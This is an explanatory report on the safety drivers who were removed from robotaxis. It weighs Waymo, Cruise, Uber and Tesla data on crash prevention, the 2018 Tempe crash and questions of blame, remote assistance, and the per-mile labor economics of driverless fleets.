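# Removing safety drivers from robotaxis: cost, lethal risk and remote oversight

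## What does a safety driver do, and what takes over when one is removed?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Passengers hail one with a phone app, and in several American cities it now arrives with nobody at the wheel. The companies that built these cars first put a paid employee, called a safety driver, in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when the software made a mistake. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, later removed the safety driver. So did Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since shut its robotaxi service, and the carmaker Tesla has done the same with some of its cars in Austin, Texas. Software now drives those cars, and remote staff help many of them at once.

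A safety driver costs money for every hour the car is on the road, but is also the last person able to stop the car from hitting someone. Removing the driver may therefore change the risk of a death as well as the cost of the ride.

### The automated driving system

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, without a person watching the road. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, lists the tasks this covers: steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers, and signaling to other people on the road. Choosing the destination is not included.

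Driving automation is usually graded from Level 0 to Level 5, using SAE International's engineering standard, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving and must "constantly supervise", according to the SAE chart printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). At Level 3, the system drives, and a person stays ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system, the kind used in driverless robotaxis, needs no such person. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* that when something breaks, a Level 3 system can rely on the human, but a Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop on its own.

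SAE International defines the levels of driving automation by the roles the design gives the person and the system, not by what either does in practice or how well the car drives. A driver who ignores the road is therefore still the driver. The web page *Driving Automation Definitions* describes a level as the developer's promise to the public, and that promise can stay the same when the safety driver is removed. Under California's rules, a car counts as an autonomous test vehicle whether or not someone is aboard to supervise it.

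A Level 4 ADS is meant to drive without human help only on the roads, and at the speeds, in the weather and during the hours, that its developer designed it for. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. A company that wants to test without a driver in California has to tell the state where and when its cars cannot drive reliably, and how a car will safely stop driving itself if it ends up in those places or conditions.

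When an automated driving system cannot continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped in a traffic lane is stable but may be blocking a fire engine. The rules have a separate term, "vehicle immobilization", for a driverless car stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it away.

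### The safety driver's jobs

California requires a safety driver to sit in the driver's seat, supervise the car and be able to take control immediately. Candidates need three years with a valid license, a nearly clean driving record and training that includes recovery from dangerous situations. Guidelines from an industry consortium that included Toyota, GM and Ford go further by making safety the operator's only responsibility, according to Autonomous Vehicle International's *OEMs collaborate to develop automated vehicle safety driver procedures* (2019). In practice, that responsibility includes several jobs, and no single person or system takes over all of them when the driver is removed.

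A safety driver watches the road independently of the software and can notice a hazard it has missed, so the car hits a pedestrian unawares only if both fail to see the person. Once the driver is removed, the onboard software has to catch its own errors, often with no one watching as a backup. Remote staff are a poor backstop because they usually step in when the software requests help, and it has no reason to request help with a hazard it has not recognized. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) allows for a remote worker who spots trouble unprompted, but it does not treat constant remote monitoring as mandatory while the car stays within its operating conditions.

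**Taking control within seconds.** This job also passes entirely to the automated driving system (ADS), which Shi and colleagues make responsible for avoiding collisions as long as it is within its operating conditions. In remote assistance, a distant worker advises the ADS, which keeps driving and may reject the advice. Bogdoll and colleagues note that this has no real-time requirement, so nobody should expect it to prevent a crash that is two seconds away. Remote driving, in which a distant worker directly controls steering, braking or speed, could do so in principle, but companies use it to get stuck cars out of the way. Tesla acknowledged that remote workers occasionally pilot its cars at up to 10 mph and called this a last resort, according to TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026). Waymo's remote staff can prompt a car to move at 2 mph.

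**A safety driver judges odd situations** at a glance, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a dark patch on the road that might be a hole or a shadow. In a driverless car, remote assistants take over this job. They can do it more easily than the safety driver's other jobs because the car can usually wait for an answer. Shi and colleagues give the example of a car that has mistaken a shadow or a road marking for an obstacle, where the assistant only has to tell the car whether it can drive over it.

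The remote worker can also be wrong. Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, questioned several companies in 2026, and all of them claimed that their ADS would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) thinks a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim. California also requires less of remote assistants, who give the advice, than of safety drivers. A remote assistant needs training and a valid license, while a remote driver must meet much the same driving-record conditions as a safety driver. Companies can set stricter rules, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes driving-history reviews, criminal background checks and drug tests for its remote staff.

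After a crash, a safety driver can get out, look under the car, help the injured, talk to the police and move the vehicle. No single replacement does all of this. At Waymo, a US-based Event Response Team coordinates with emergency services and manages the steps after a collision, and it is the only remote team that can move a stopped car, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported. Field crews retrieve cars that cannot move.

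Police and firefighters also take over some of the safety driver's work. The California DMV requires companies to publish a plan that explains to them how to approach the car, disconnect its power, get passengers out and clear it from the road. From July 2026, companies applying for a driverless testing permit for ordinary cars must also certify that staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds. The phone line is a decent substitute for speaking to a driver, but in the minutes before anyone reaches the scene, nobody can do the driver's physical tasks unless a passenger or passer-by steps in.

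**Safety drivers can be held legally responsible for how the car drives.** In California, they must obey traffic law whether they or the automated driving system (ADS) is driving. In 2018, an Uber automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that prosecutors had considered criminal charges against her.

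In a driverless car, the company takes the driver's place, at least in part. *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that under the 2026 rules, police in California can cite the company for moving violations when no human driver is present. To test cars with or without a driver, a company must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages. So there is a company to pay fines and damages, but it is much less clear that any one person takes on the safety driver's risk of a criminal charge.

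### From two employees to an empty car

Companies have several ways to staff a car between a full crew and nobody, listed below in order of how much a human can still do.

Uber began with two employees in each car and encouraged its operators to report colleagues who broke the safety rules, so the two also checked each other. According to IEEE Spectrum, Uber switched to a single operator in October 2017, about five months before the death in Tempe.

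The ordinary safety driver is a single employee behind the wheel, who can do every job described above but has nobody alongside to notice when their attention slips.

An employee sitting in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor can watch the road and deal with a crash scene, but has only limited means to stop the car and cannot easily steer it. Tesla began its robotaxi service with these monitors, and most of its Austin cars still had one early in 2026, according to TechYes. California does not accept a monitor as a substitute for a safety driver, so a company testing there with nobody in the driver's seat needs a driverless permit, even if an employee is in the passenger seat.

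A company car follows the robotaxi, and the staff in it can reach it quickly if it gets stranded or crashes. But they see the road from behind the robotaxi, and they cannot act to prevent a collision unless they have a remote stop button.

Once the safety driver is removed, only remote staff are left to assist the car. Driving on public roads with no company employee in the car is called driverless operation, or "rider-only" at Waymo. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time. The assistance ratio is the number of vehicles per remote assistant on duty, and it roughly indicates how thinly a company spreads its human attention. Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that a car with no safety driver needs far more rigorous safeguards on remote assistance than one with a human backup at the wheel. That seems right, since a safety driver can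 immediately correct a remote worker's bad advice.

A company does not have to go through all of these arrangements. According to Inside Global Tech, California requires only three steps, in order: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. Before applying to test without a safety driver, a maker of ordinary cars must log at least 50,000 autonomous miles with safety drivers across the intended operating area.

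### Lethal risk, and the claim under test

"Lethal risk" here means a small chance, on each mile a car drives, that someone dies. Suppose for illustration that the chance is one in a hundred million. No passenger would notice it, but a fleet that drove two hundred million miles a year would kill two people in an average year, and the company could not predict who they would be.

Riders chose to get in, but pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars also bear this risk without being asked. The woman who died in Tempe was on foot. Human drivers impose the same kind of risk on the same people every day, also without asking, so the lack of consent does not by itself count against robotaxis. The important questions are whether removing the safety driver raises or lowers the risk, and who made that decision and on what grounds.

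A critic could say that companies removed safety drivers mainly to save on wages, and so delegated lethal risk to software, which now makes split-second decisions without a person there to correct them. This criticism combines a claim about motive with a claim about danger, and either could be true without the other. A company could remove drivers purely to save money and still end up with fewer deaths, or remove them because it sincerely trusted its software and be mistaken.

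The main reply is that the driver left because the software had become safer. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) fits this view. In that account, Waymo's ADS is responsible for every driving decision and the remote team only assists it, so the safety driver was part of testing and would be removed once the system was ready. The saved wage is then a result of good engineering. The Tempe crash also gives this reply some support, because a safety driver who watches as badly as that operator did adds very little. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, with the car moving at 39 mph.

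Testing the reply requires looking at what each company knew when it removed its safety drivers and at the crashes that followed. Much of the crash data comes from the Standing General Order, a 2021 federal order, since amended, that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Researchers compare such data with a human benchmark, the crash rate expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

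A permit is not a substitute for this evidence. California asks a company for a structured argument that its system poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules don't define that term, as Inside Global Tech points out. The human benchmark is also incomplete, because it compares a driverless car with an ordinary human driver. A company deciding whether to remove a safety driver is choosing between its software alone and the same software with a trained person watching it. A robotaxi without a safety driver could be safer than the average motorist and still be more dangerous than it was with one. How much more dangerous depends on how often safety drivers catch the software's mistakes.

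## How well does a person in the car prevent crashes?

Waymo has published the most direct estimate, from its cars around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. Whenever a safety driver took over from the ADS, Waymo's engineers used the car's sensor recordings and the same version of the software to simulate what the ADS would have done over the next few seconds. If the car's simulated path crossed someone else's, they also simulated how that person would have braked or swerved. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, reported 29 contacts in 6.1 million miles that would have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over. The same data include 18 real contacts, one of them with nobody at the wheel. By this estimate, safety drivers prevented about three in five of the contacts their cars would otherwise have had. Five of the eight worst events, those violent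 enough to set off an airbag, happened only in the simulator.

The simulator is Waymo's own, and it assumes a single typical reaction from each road user, although real reactions vary a lot. None of the 47 events looked likely to cause a severe or life-threatening injury, so the study can't show how many deaths a safety driver prevents. Nearly all involved a mistake by someone outside the Waymo car, which suggests that the safety drivers were mostly making up for other people's errors.

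A few years earlier, most of the contacts that safety drivers prevented would have been the software's fault. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, ran similar simulations on 69 takeovers that its drivers had made for safety reasons. According to Fortune (2016), the drivers had prevented 13 contacts, and the software would have been at fault in 10. Five of the 13 came during 370,000 miles of driving in 2015, or one every 74,000 miles, compared with one every 210,000 miles in Phoenix. The comparison is loose because the places and simulators differ, but it suggests that the job is difficult because drivers must stay alert for events that rarely happen. At the Phoenix rate, a safety driver who covered 100 miles a shift would have prevented one contact in roughly 2,100 shifts.

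### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, which researchers call automation complacency. Supervisors get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. Researchers have found this complacency in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in simulated industrial plants. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviewed this research and concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

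In the fall of 2012, Google lent automated Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention the whole time and knew that a camera was filming them, but one still turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build a car that needed no human intervention, partly because it also wanted to serve people who cannot drive. The post does not mention wages, but a company blog probably wouldn't.

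These volunteers were commuters, and Google kept trained safety drivers in its test cars for years afterwards. The volunteers' lapses are a good reason not to sell a car that hands control back to its owner at short notice, but they are weaker evidence against paying a professional to watch the road.

Professional safety drivers can catch many mistakes when mistakes are frequent. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied safety drivers who sat in cars in Las Vegas while 25 trainees drove them remotely. The safety drivers corrected the trainees 183 times over 14,292 km, or about once every 50 miles. The trainees announced their next move, which made errors easier to spot, and the count leaves out any error the safety driver missed. It is also much easier to stay alert when you have to act every 50 miles than when you have to act every 210,000 miles.

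Even a willing supervisor may not take over in time. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the moment the car asks for help until the driver deliberately steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. In one of them, Zhang and colleagues found mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. A car at 45 mph travels about 180 feet in 2.72 seconds. Favarò and colleagues found shorter means, from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, in 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers.

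In another experiment from the review, Körber and colleagues timed urgent takeovers by younger and older drivers in light, medium and heavy traffic, with and without a phone conversation. Younger drivers who were not on the phone took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, presumably because heavy traffic gave them more to take in. The phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds in every condition. The standard deviation in heavy traffic was 1.17 seconds, so a fair number of drivers needed more than four seconds.

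These takeover experiments measure response time from an alert, but a safety driver often gets no alert when the software has misread the road. However, a safety driver should already be watching, with hands near the wheel, while many participants in the experiments are busy with something else.

### The crash in Tempe

In the Uber crash of March 18, 2018, both the software and the safety driver failed. At about 10 p.m., Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental automated driving system was approaching at 44 mph.

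The NTSB investigators reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's data. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times. It labeled her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, an unknown object at 1.5 seconds, and a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

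The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed the ADS to delay emergency braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert during that second. If braking at the permitted limit of 0.71 g could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

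The Volvo also had factory-installed automatic emergency braking. Uber's setup disabled it whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

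That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to prevent the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, which Tempe police identified as *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. A camera in the cabin showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react, and the NTSB judged that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The takeover experiments suggest that this was not much time.

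Before Uber switched to single operators the previous fall, Vasquez would have had a colleague beside her, whose main job was to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars. The decision was about scale, which in practice is close to cost, since even after the change Uber's Tempe center employed 254 operators for 40 cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away at the tablet, and removed someone who could have noticed a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

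Uber could also have caught the phone use earlier. Its supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin videos, though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule that way in less than a year. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

When testing resumed that December, Uber put two people in each car again and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. So a company can address inattention among its safety drivers without removing them, but paying a second person in each car raises the cost of every mile.

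### Who took the blame

In March 2019, a county attorney in Arizona found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. As of that November, prosecutors had not decided whether to charge Vasquez, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

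This may be an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over what the system did, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

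The Tempe case fits this only in part. Vasquez did not program the one-second delay, disable the Volvo's brakes or take away the second operator, yet she alone faced criminal charges. But she did have control that night, with a working brake pedal and a clear view of the road, and she was streaming a show against company rules.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, spread responsibility more widely than the courts did. It found that Vasquez's inattention was the probable cause, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak oversight of operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That matters for Elish's argument, because a company that relies on people to make up for the brakes it has disabled should expect some of them to fail. Vasquez was at fault, but she probably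 took more than her share of the blame.

### Comparing supervised and driverless cars

Public records contain little information about crashes that safety drivers prevent. Chen and Shladover (2024) point out in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* that nobody files a crash report when a safety driver prevents a crash. California tried to record these events by having companies report "disengagements", the occasions during testing when the automated driving system stops driving or a safety driver takes over. But the state's definition was too imprecise for companies to report disengagements consistently, and companies stopped reporting them after entering commercial service.

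The share of disengagements that prevent a crash also depends heavily on which ones researchers study. In Phoenix, Schwall and colleagues found that more than 99.9% of all disengagements would have led to no contact if the driver had not taken over. Chen and Shladover report that Song and colleagues, who studied the events leading up to crashes, concluded that 68% of disengagements came when a collision was otherwise imminent. A high number of disengagements may therefore mean bad software or just cautious drivers. The number can also fall because drivers have stopped watching and take over less often.

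Crash rates avoid some of these problems. Chen and Shladover compared supervised and driverless cars on the streets of San Francisco, excluding freeways:

| Operation | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, several companies | 9,206,603 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Driverless Waymo | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Driverless Cruise, unpaid rides | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Driverless Cruise, paid rides | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 |

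In these figures, Waymo's crash rate was no higher without a safety driver, but that comparison rests on only 14 driverless crashes. Waymo's true driverless rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 24 per million miles, which is half to one and a half times the supervised rate. Cruise's driverless rate was about four times the supervised one, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Part of that gap may come from reporting, because some of the driverless counts come from federal reports that included even the slightest contact. The data end before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

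The bigger difficulty in comparing supervised and driverless cars is that companies remove safety drivers first where the software is already best, and keep them for new software and unfamiliar streets. In San Francisco, the driverless cars also drove more at night, with fewer people about, while the figure for supervised cars combines companies whose systems were at different stages. Software updates complicate the comparison further. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers.

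Comparing a company's driverless cars with its earlier supervised cars can mislead, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the company's old software would crash 20 times per million miles on its own and 10 times with a safety driver, while its new software would crash 8 times on its own and 4 times with a safety driver. If the company removes the drivers when it upgrades the software, its crash rate falls from 10 to 8, but that is double the rate it would have had if it had kept them. This kind of selection should also have made Cruise's driverless cars look safer, which makes their high crash rate more worrying.

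National data can't show how well a person in the car prevents crashes either. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crashes that companies reported under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024. Their sample had 211 crashes with only an in-car driver supervising and 484 in driverless operation. They could not calculate a supervised crash rate, because no federal rule requires companies to report mileage and Waymo publishes only its driverless miles. They want companies to report supervised and driverless miles separately, by month and location.

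Even with those figures, the supervised and driverless cars would be running different software in different places. Waymo's Phoenix simulations avoid this problem by comparing the same car and software at the same moment, with and without the safety driver's intervention, but they cover only software from 2019. To show how much removing a safety driver reduces safety today, a company would have to publish the same analysis for the software release it is about to run without one.

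## How much does the driver cost, and when does removal pay?

A company pays a safety driver by the hour but earns its fares by the mile, so the driver's cost is easiest to judge per mile. Suppose a worker costs w dollars an hour and looks after N cars, each of which covers v miles an hour. Then:

labor cost per mile = w / (N × v)

N × v is simply the distance that one worker's cars cover in an hour. As an example, let the worker cost $30 an hour and let each car average 15 mph, counting stops. A safety driver has only one car, so each mile costs $2.00 in labor. A remote worker can look after several cars at once, which brings the cost down:

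| Cars per worker (N) | Labor cost per mile | Share of the $2.00 saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | none |
| 3 | $0.67 | 67% |
| 10 | $0.20 | 90% |
| 40 | $0.05 | 97.5% |

Most of the saving comes from the first few cars assigned to each worker. Going from one car per worker to three saves $1.33 a mile, while going from 10 to 40 saves 15 cents. On labor cost alone, a company therefore has a strong reason to take the driver out of the car but a much weaker one to keep adding cars per remote worker. *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) found a similar pattern in a cost model based on rides in working robotaxis, company and government documents, and 27 interviews. Costs were very sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number was low, but companies reached economies of scale fairly quickly.

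The weaker reason still matters in a big fleet. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At that pace, 15 cents a mile comes to about $20 million a year.

### Better numbers for the formula

The $30 and the 15 mph are round numbers. *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a study of how a city could combine buses with on-demand taxis, uses a taxi driver's wage of $16.67 an hour and a speed of 12 mph, which gives $1.39 a mile. A safety driver probably costs more, because the company also has to recruit, train and supervise its drivers and pay payroll taxes and benefits. At $30 an hour and 12 mph, the cost would be $2.50 a mile, so $2.00 is a reasonable middle figure.

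The number of cars per remote worker is less certain. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) puts it at six today and 26 in 2035. A year earlier, Goldman Sachs estimated three, rising to 10 in 2030 and 35 in 2040. With the wage and speed in the example, remote staff cost $0.33 a mile at six cars per worker and $0.08 at 26. These analysts' estimates deserve some caution, since the figure for the current ratio doubled in a year. Waymo has roughly 70 remote assistants on duty, which suggests that its own ratio is higher still.

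A driverless car needs other workers besides remote assistants. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), in *Shifting, Not Shrinking*, took 11 robotaxi rides in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 13 experts to find out who does a taxi driver's other work. Besides remote staff and field crews, they found service technicians, who clean the cars, refuel or charge them, start up the software and download the data. Ordinary taxis need mechanics too, but a robotaxi's mechanics also maintain its sensors and computers. Earlier simulations often set a robotaxi's labor cost to zero, which leaves out all of these workers.

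In the 2024 model, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that switching from taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, leaving 24 to 43 for every 100 in a taxi service, and that the remaining jobs would tend to pay better. If labor costs fell in the same proportion as jobs, the $2.00 would drop to between $0.48 and $0.86, equivalent to one worker for every two to four cars. This conversion is rough because not all of a taxi company's frontline staff are drivers, but it suggests that counting only remote assistants overstates the saving.

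### Why a car with a safety driver costs more than a taxi

A robotaxi with a safety driver has all the costs of a taxi plus the costs of the automation. The transit study estimates that owning and running a new car costs $0.82 a mile. With the driver's $1.39, a taxi costs $2.21 a mile before regulatory costs, and the study rounds the total up to $3. A robotaxi company that keeps its safety drivers pays at least as much for the driver and the car, and also pays for sensors, computers, detailed maps, remote staff and engineers.

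Empty driving raises the safety driver's cost per passenger mile. Using California Public Utilities Commission data, Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the state had no rider on board in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second. At that rate, the fare for each mile with a passenger has to cover 1.92 miles of driving. A safety driver who costs $2.00 per mile driven would cost $3.84 per mile with a passenger. Goldman Sachs puts the price of an average US rideshare trip at more than $2 a mile, and GM put it at about $3 in 2019. At either price, the safety driver's pay alone would exceed the fare.

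Ride-hailing companies avoid much of this problem because their drivers supply their own cars and bear part of the cost of waiting for a fare. A safety driver is paid the whole time, including while waiting. A two-person crew like Uber's would double the cost to $4.00 per mile driven.

A company can therefore treat supervised driving as a development expense but can't run it profitably at ordinary fares. This is strong evidence that cost made companies want to remove the driver eventually, but it doesn't show that cost determined when they did it. A company that waited two more years for better software would still have had the same reason to remove the driver.

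### Was the driver the main barrier to growth?

In 2017, General Motors' finance chief, Chuck Stevens, told investors that the cost of a ride could fall from about $2.50 a mile to below $1 by 2025, with profit margins of 20% to 30%, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019) reported later GM figures of about $3 a mile with a driver and $1 without one, a difference that happens to match the $2.00 in the example. Besides removing the driver, GM needed cheaper cars that lasted longer and were in use at least half the time, according to WardsAuto.

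A rough cost breakdown of a robotaxi mile helps test the claim. The depreciation and insurance figures below are Goldman Sachs estimates. The labor figures come from the formula, using Goldman's ratios for the remote workers.

| Cost per mile driven | Recent | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, if the car has one | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Remote workers | $0.33 | $0.08 (2035) |
| Depreciation of the car and its sensors | $0.35 | $0.14 (2035) |
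| Insurance | $0.50 | $0.23 (2040) |

The safety driver is by far the largest cost in the table, but the table leaves out cleaning, charging, repairs, depots, field crews and development, which may make up most of a small fleet's costs. *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Boston Consulting Group, estimates that a robotaxi service initially costs $5 to $10 per kilometer, or about $8 to $16 a mile. If that is right, a driver at $2.00 a mile would make up only 11% to 20% of the cost of a supervised car, and a ride would still cost far more than a taxi after the driver was removed.

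Fleet size reconciles the two consultancies' accounts. A depot, a map and a team of engineers cost roughly the same whether they serve 200 cars or 2,000, so their cost per mile drops as the fleet grows, while each additional safety driver costs as much as the first. Goldman Sachs expects the total cost of a driverless mile to fall below $1 in the US by 2035, and Hagenmaier and colleagues expect about $1.29. With a safety driver on board, those miles would cost around $3, and the driver would account for most of that.

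So the driver was a small part of the problem for a company with a few hundred cars, but would have been most of it for a company with tens of thousands. The other barriers vary considerably in importance.

Depreciation, the value a car loses as it wears out, is 35 cents a mile, already much less than a driver's wage. Goldman Sachs expects it to keep falling as companies design hardware specifically for robotaxis and use fewer cameras in newer models. Buying the cars still takes a lot of money up front. In *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026), the Eno Center for Transportation lists vehicles and digital infrastructure as the high fixed costs of the business and expects robotaxis to operate alongside human-driven ride-hailing and private cars.

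**Depots and new cities.** Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that a company spends $15 million to $30 million to start service in a US city, mostly on software, connectivity and mapping. If removing the driver saves $2.00 a mile in wages, the company recovers that money in 7.5 to 15 million miles, which Waymo's Californian fleet now drives in less than a month and a half. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because setting up chargers, parking and staff and getting approval for driverless service can each take two years, though a company can do some of this work in parallel. Operators then add only 250 to 300 cars a year in each city, and Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that they need 15,000 to 20,000 cars across 10 to 15 cities to break even.

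**Idle time.** Robotaxis still drive almost half their miles without passengers, as do conventional ride-hailing cars, according to a study of California's first thousand days of commercial service reported by Streetsblog SF (2026). Hubbard suggests that Waymo's fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that the company was moving cars around to prepare for new territory. Removing the driver makes an empty mile cheaper, which may be part of the reason a company tolerates so many. But an empty car still uses staff time, and Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, even as the share of empty miles rose.

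**Insurance.** At Goldman's rate of 50 cents a mile, insurance costs more than the car's depreciation, and the price looks high for Waymo's record. Jang cites nine property-damage claims and two injury claims by third parties over 25.3 million driverless miles. Premiums on those miles would come to $12.7 million, or more than $1 million per claim. But premiums also cover other losses, including damage to an expensive car, and insurers have to allow for a rare crash that costs tens of millions of dollars. They also have little data when a company enters a new city. If premiums fall as the record grows, a good safety record will also save money.

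**Development.** Some companies spent more than $10 billion on research before they launched a service, according to Hagenmaier and colleagues. At $2.00 a mile, saved wages would take 5 billion miles to reach $10 billion, or about 37 years at the current pace of Waymo's Californian fleet. Most of this money, by far the largest sum on the list, went into building a car that could do without a driver, so it would be odd to compare it with the driver's cost as a rival barrier.

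Academic studies have disagreed about whether robotaxis are cheap, largely because they used different comparisons. Freedman, Kim and Muennig (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*, ran a simulation with Waymo data and found that automated taxis cost less than taxis with human drivers. Nunes and Hernandez (2020), in *Autonomous taxis & public health*, compared their cost with that of private cars. Washington Examiner's *No cost advantage for robotaxis* reported that an earlier version of that work put fares in San Francisco at $1.58 to $6.01 a mile, against $1.61 for owning a car. Fares were high mainly because taxis spend time without a passenger. The Drive's *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis* also lists licensing, insurance, cleaning and safety oversight as costs.

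Both results can be true, because removing the driver can make a taxi cheaper than other taxis but still more expensive than a private car. Kaplan and colleagues, whose model draws on real services, also found that robotaxis cost less to operate than other taxis, although labor is still a significant cost. They found that utilization and annual mileage matter most to whether robotaxis can compete.

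GM's own experience counts against the strong form of the claim. Cruise drove more than 5 million driverless miles, yet when GM stopped funding the robotaxi business it cited the "considerable time and expense required to scale", according to S&P Global. GM had other reasons to leave by then, so this is not a clean test. But its exit fits the cost estimates, in which a company has to remove the driver to make money but would keep losing money for years afterwards.

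### How dangerous can a driverless car be and still pay?

The wage saving can also be compared directly with the cost of crashes. Suppose that a car with a safety driver causes harm at the same rate as an ordinary human driver, and that this harm costs h dollars a mile. Removing the driver saves s dollars a mile and multiplies the harm by k. The harm now costs k × h, which is (k − 1) × h more than before. If the company pays for all of it, removal pays as long as the saving is larger than the increase:

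s > (k − 1) × h

Dividing by h and rearranging gives the break-even:

k < 1 + s/h

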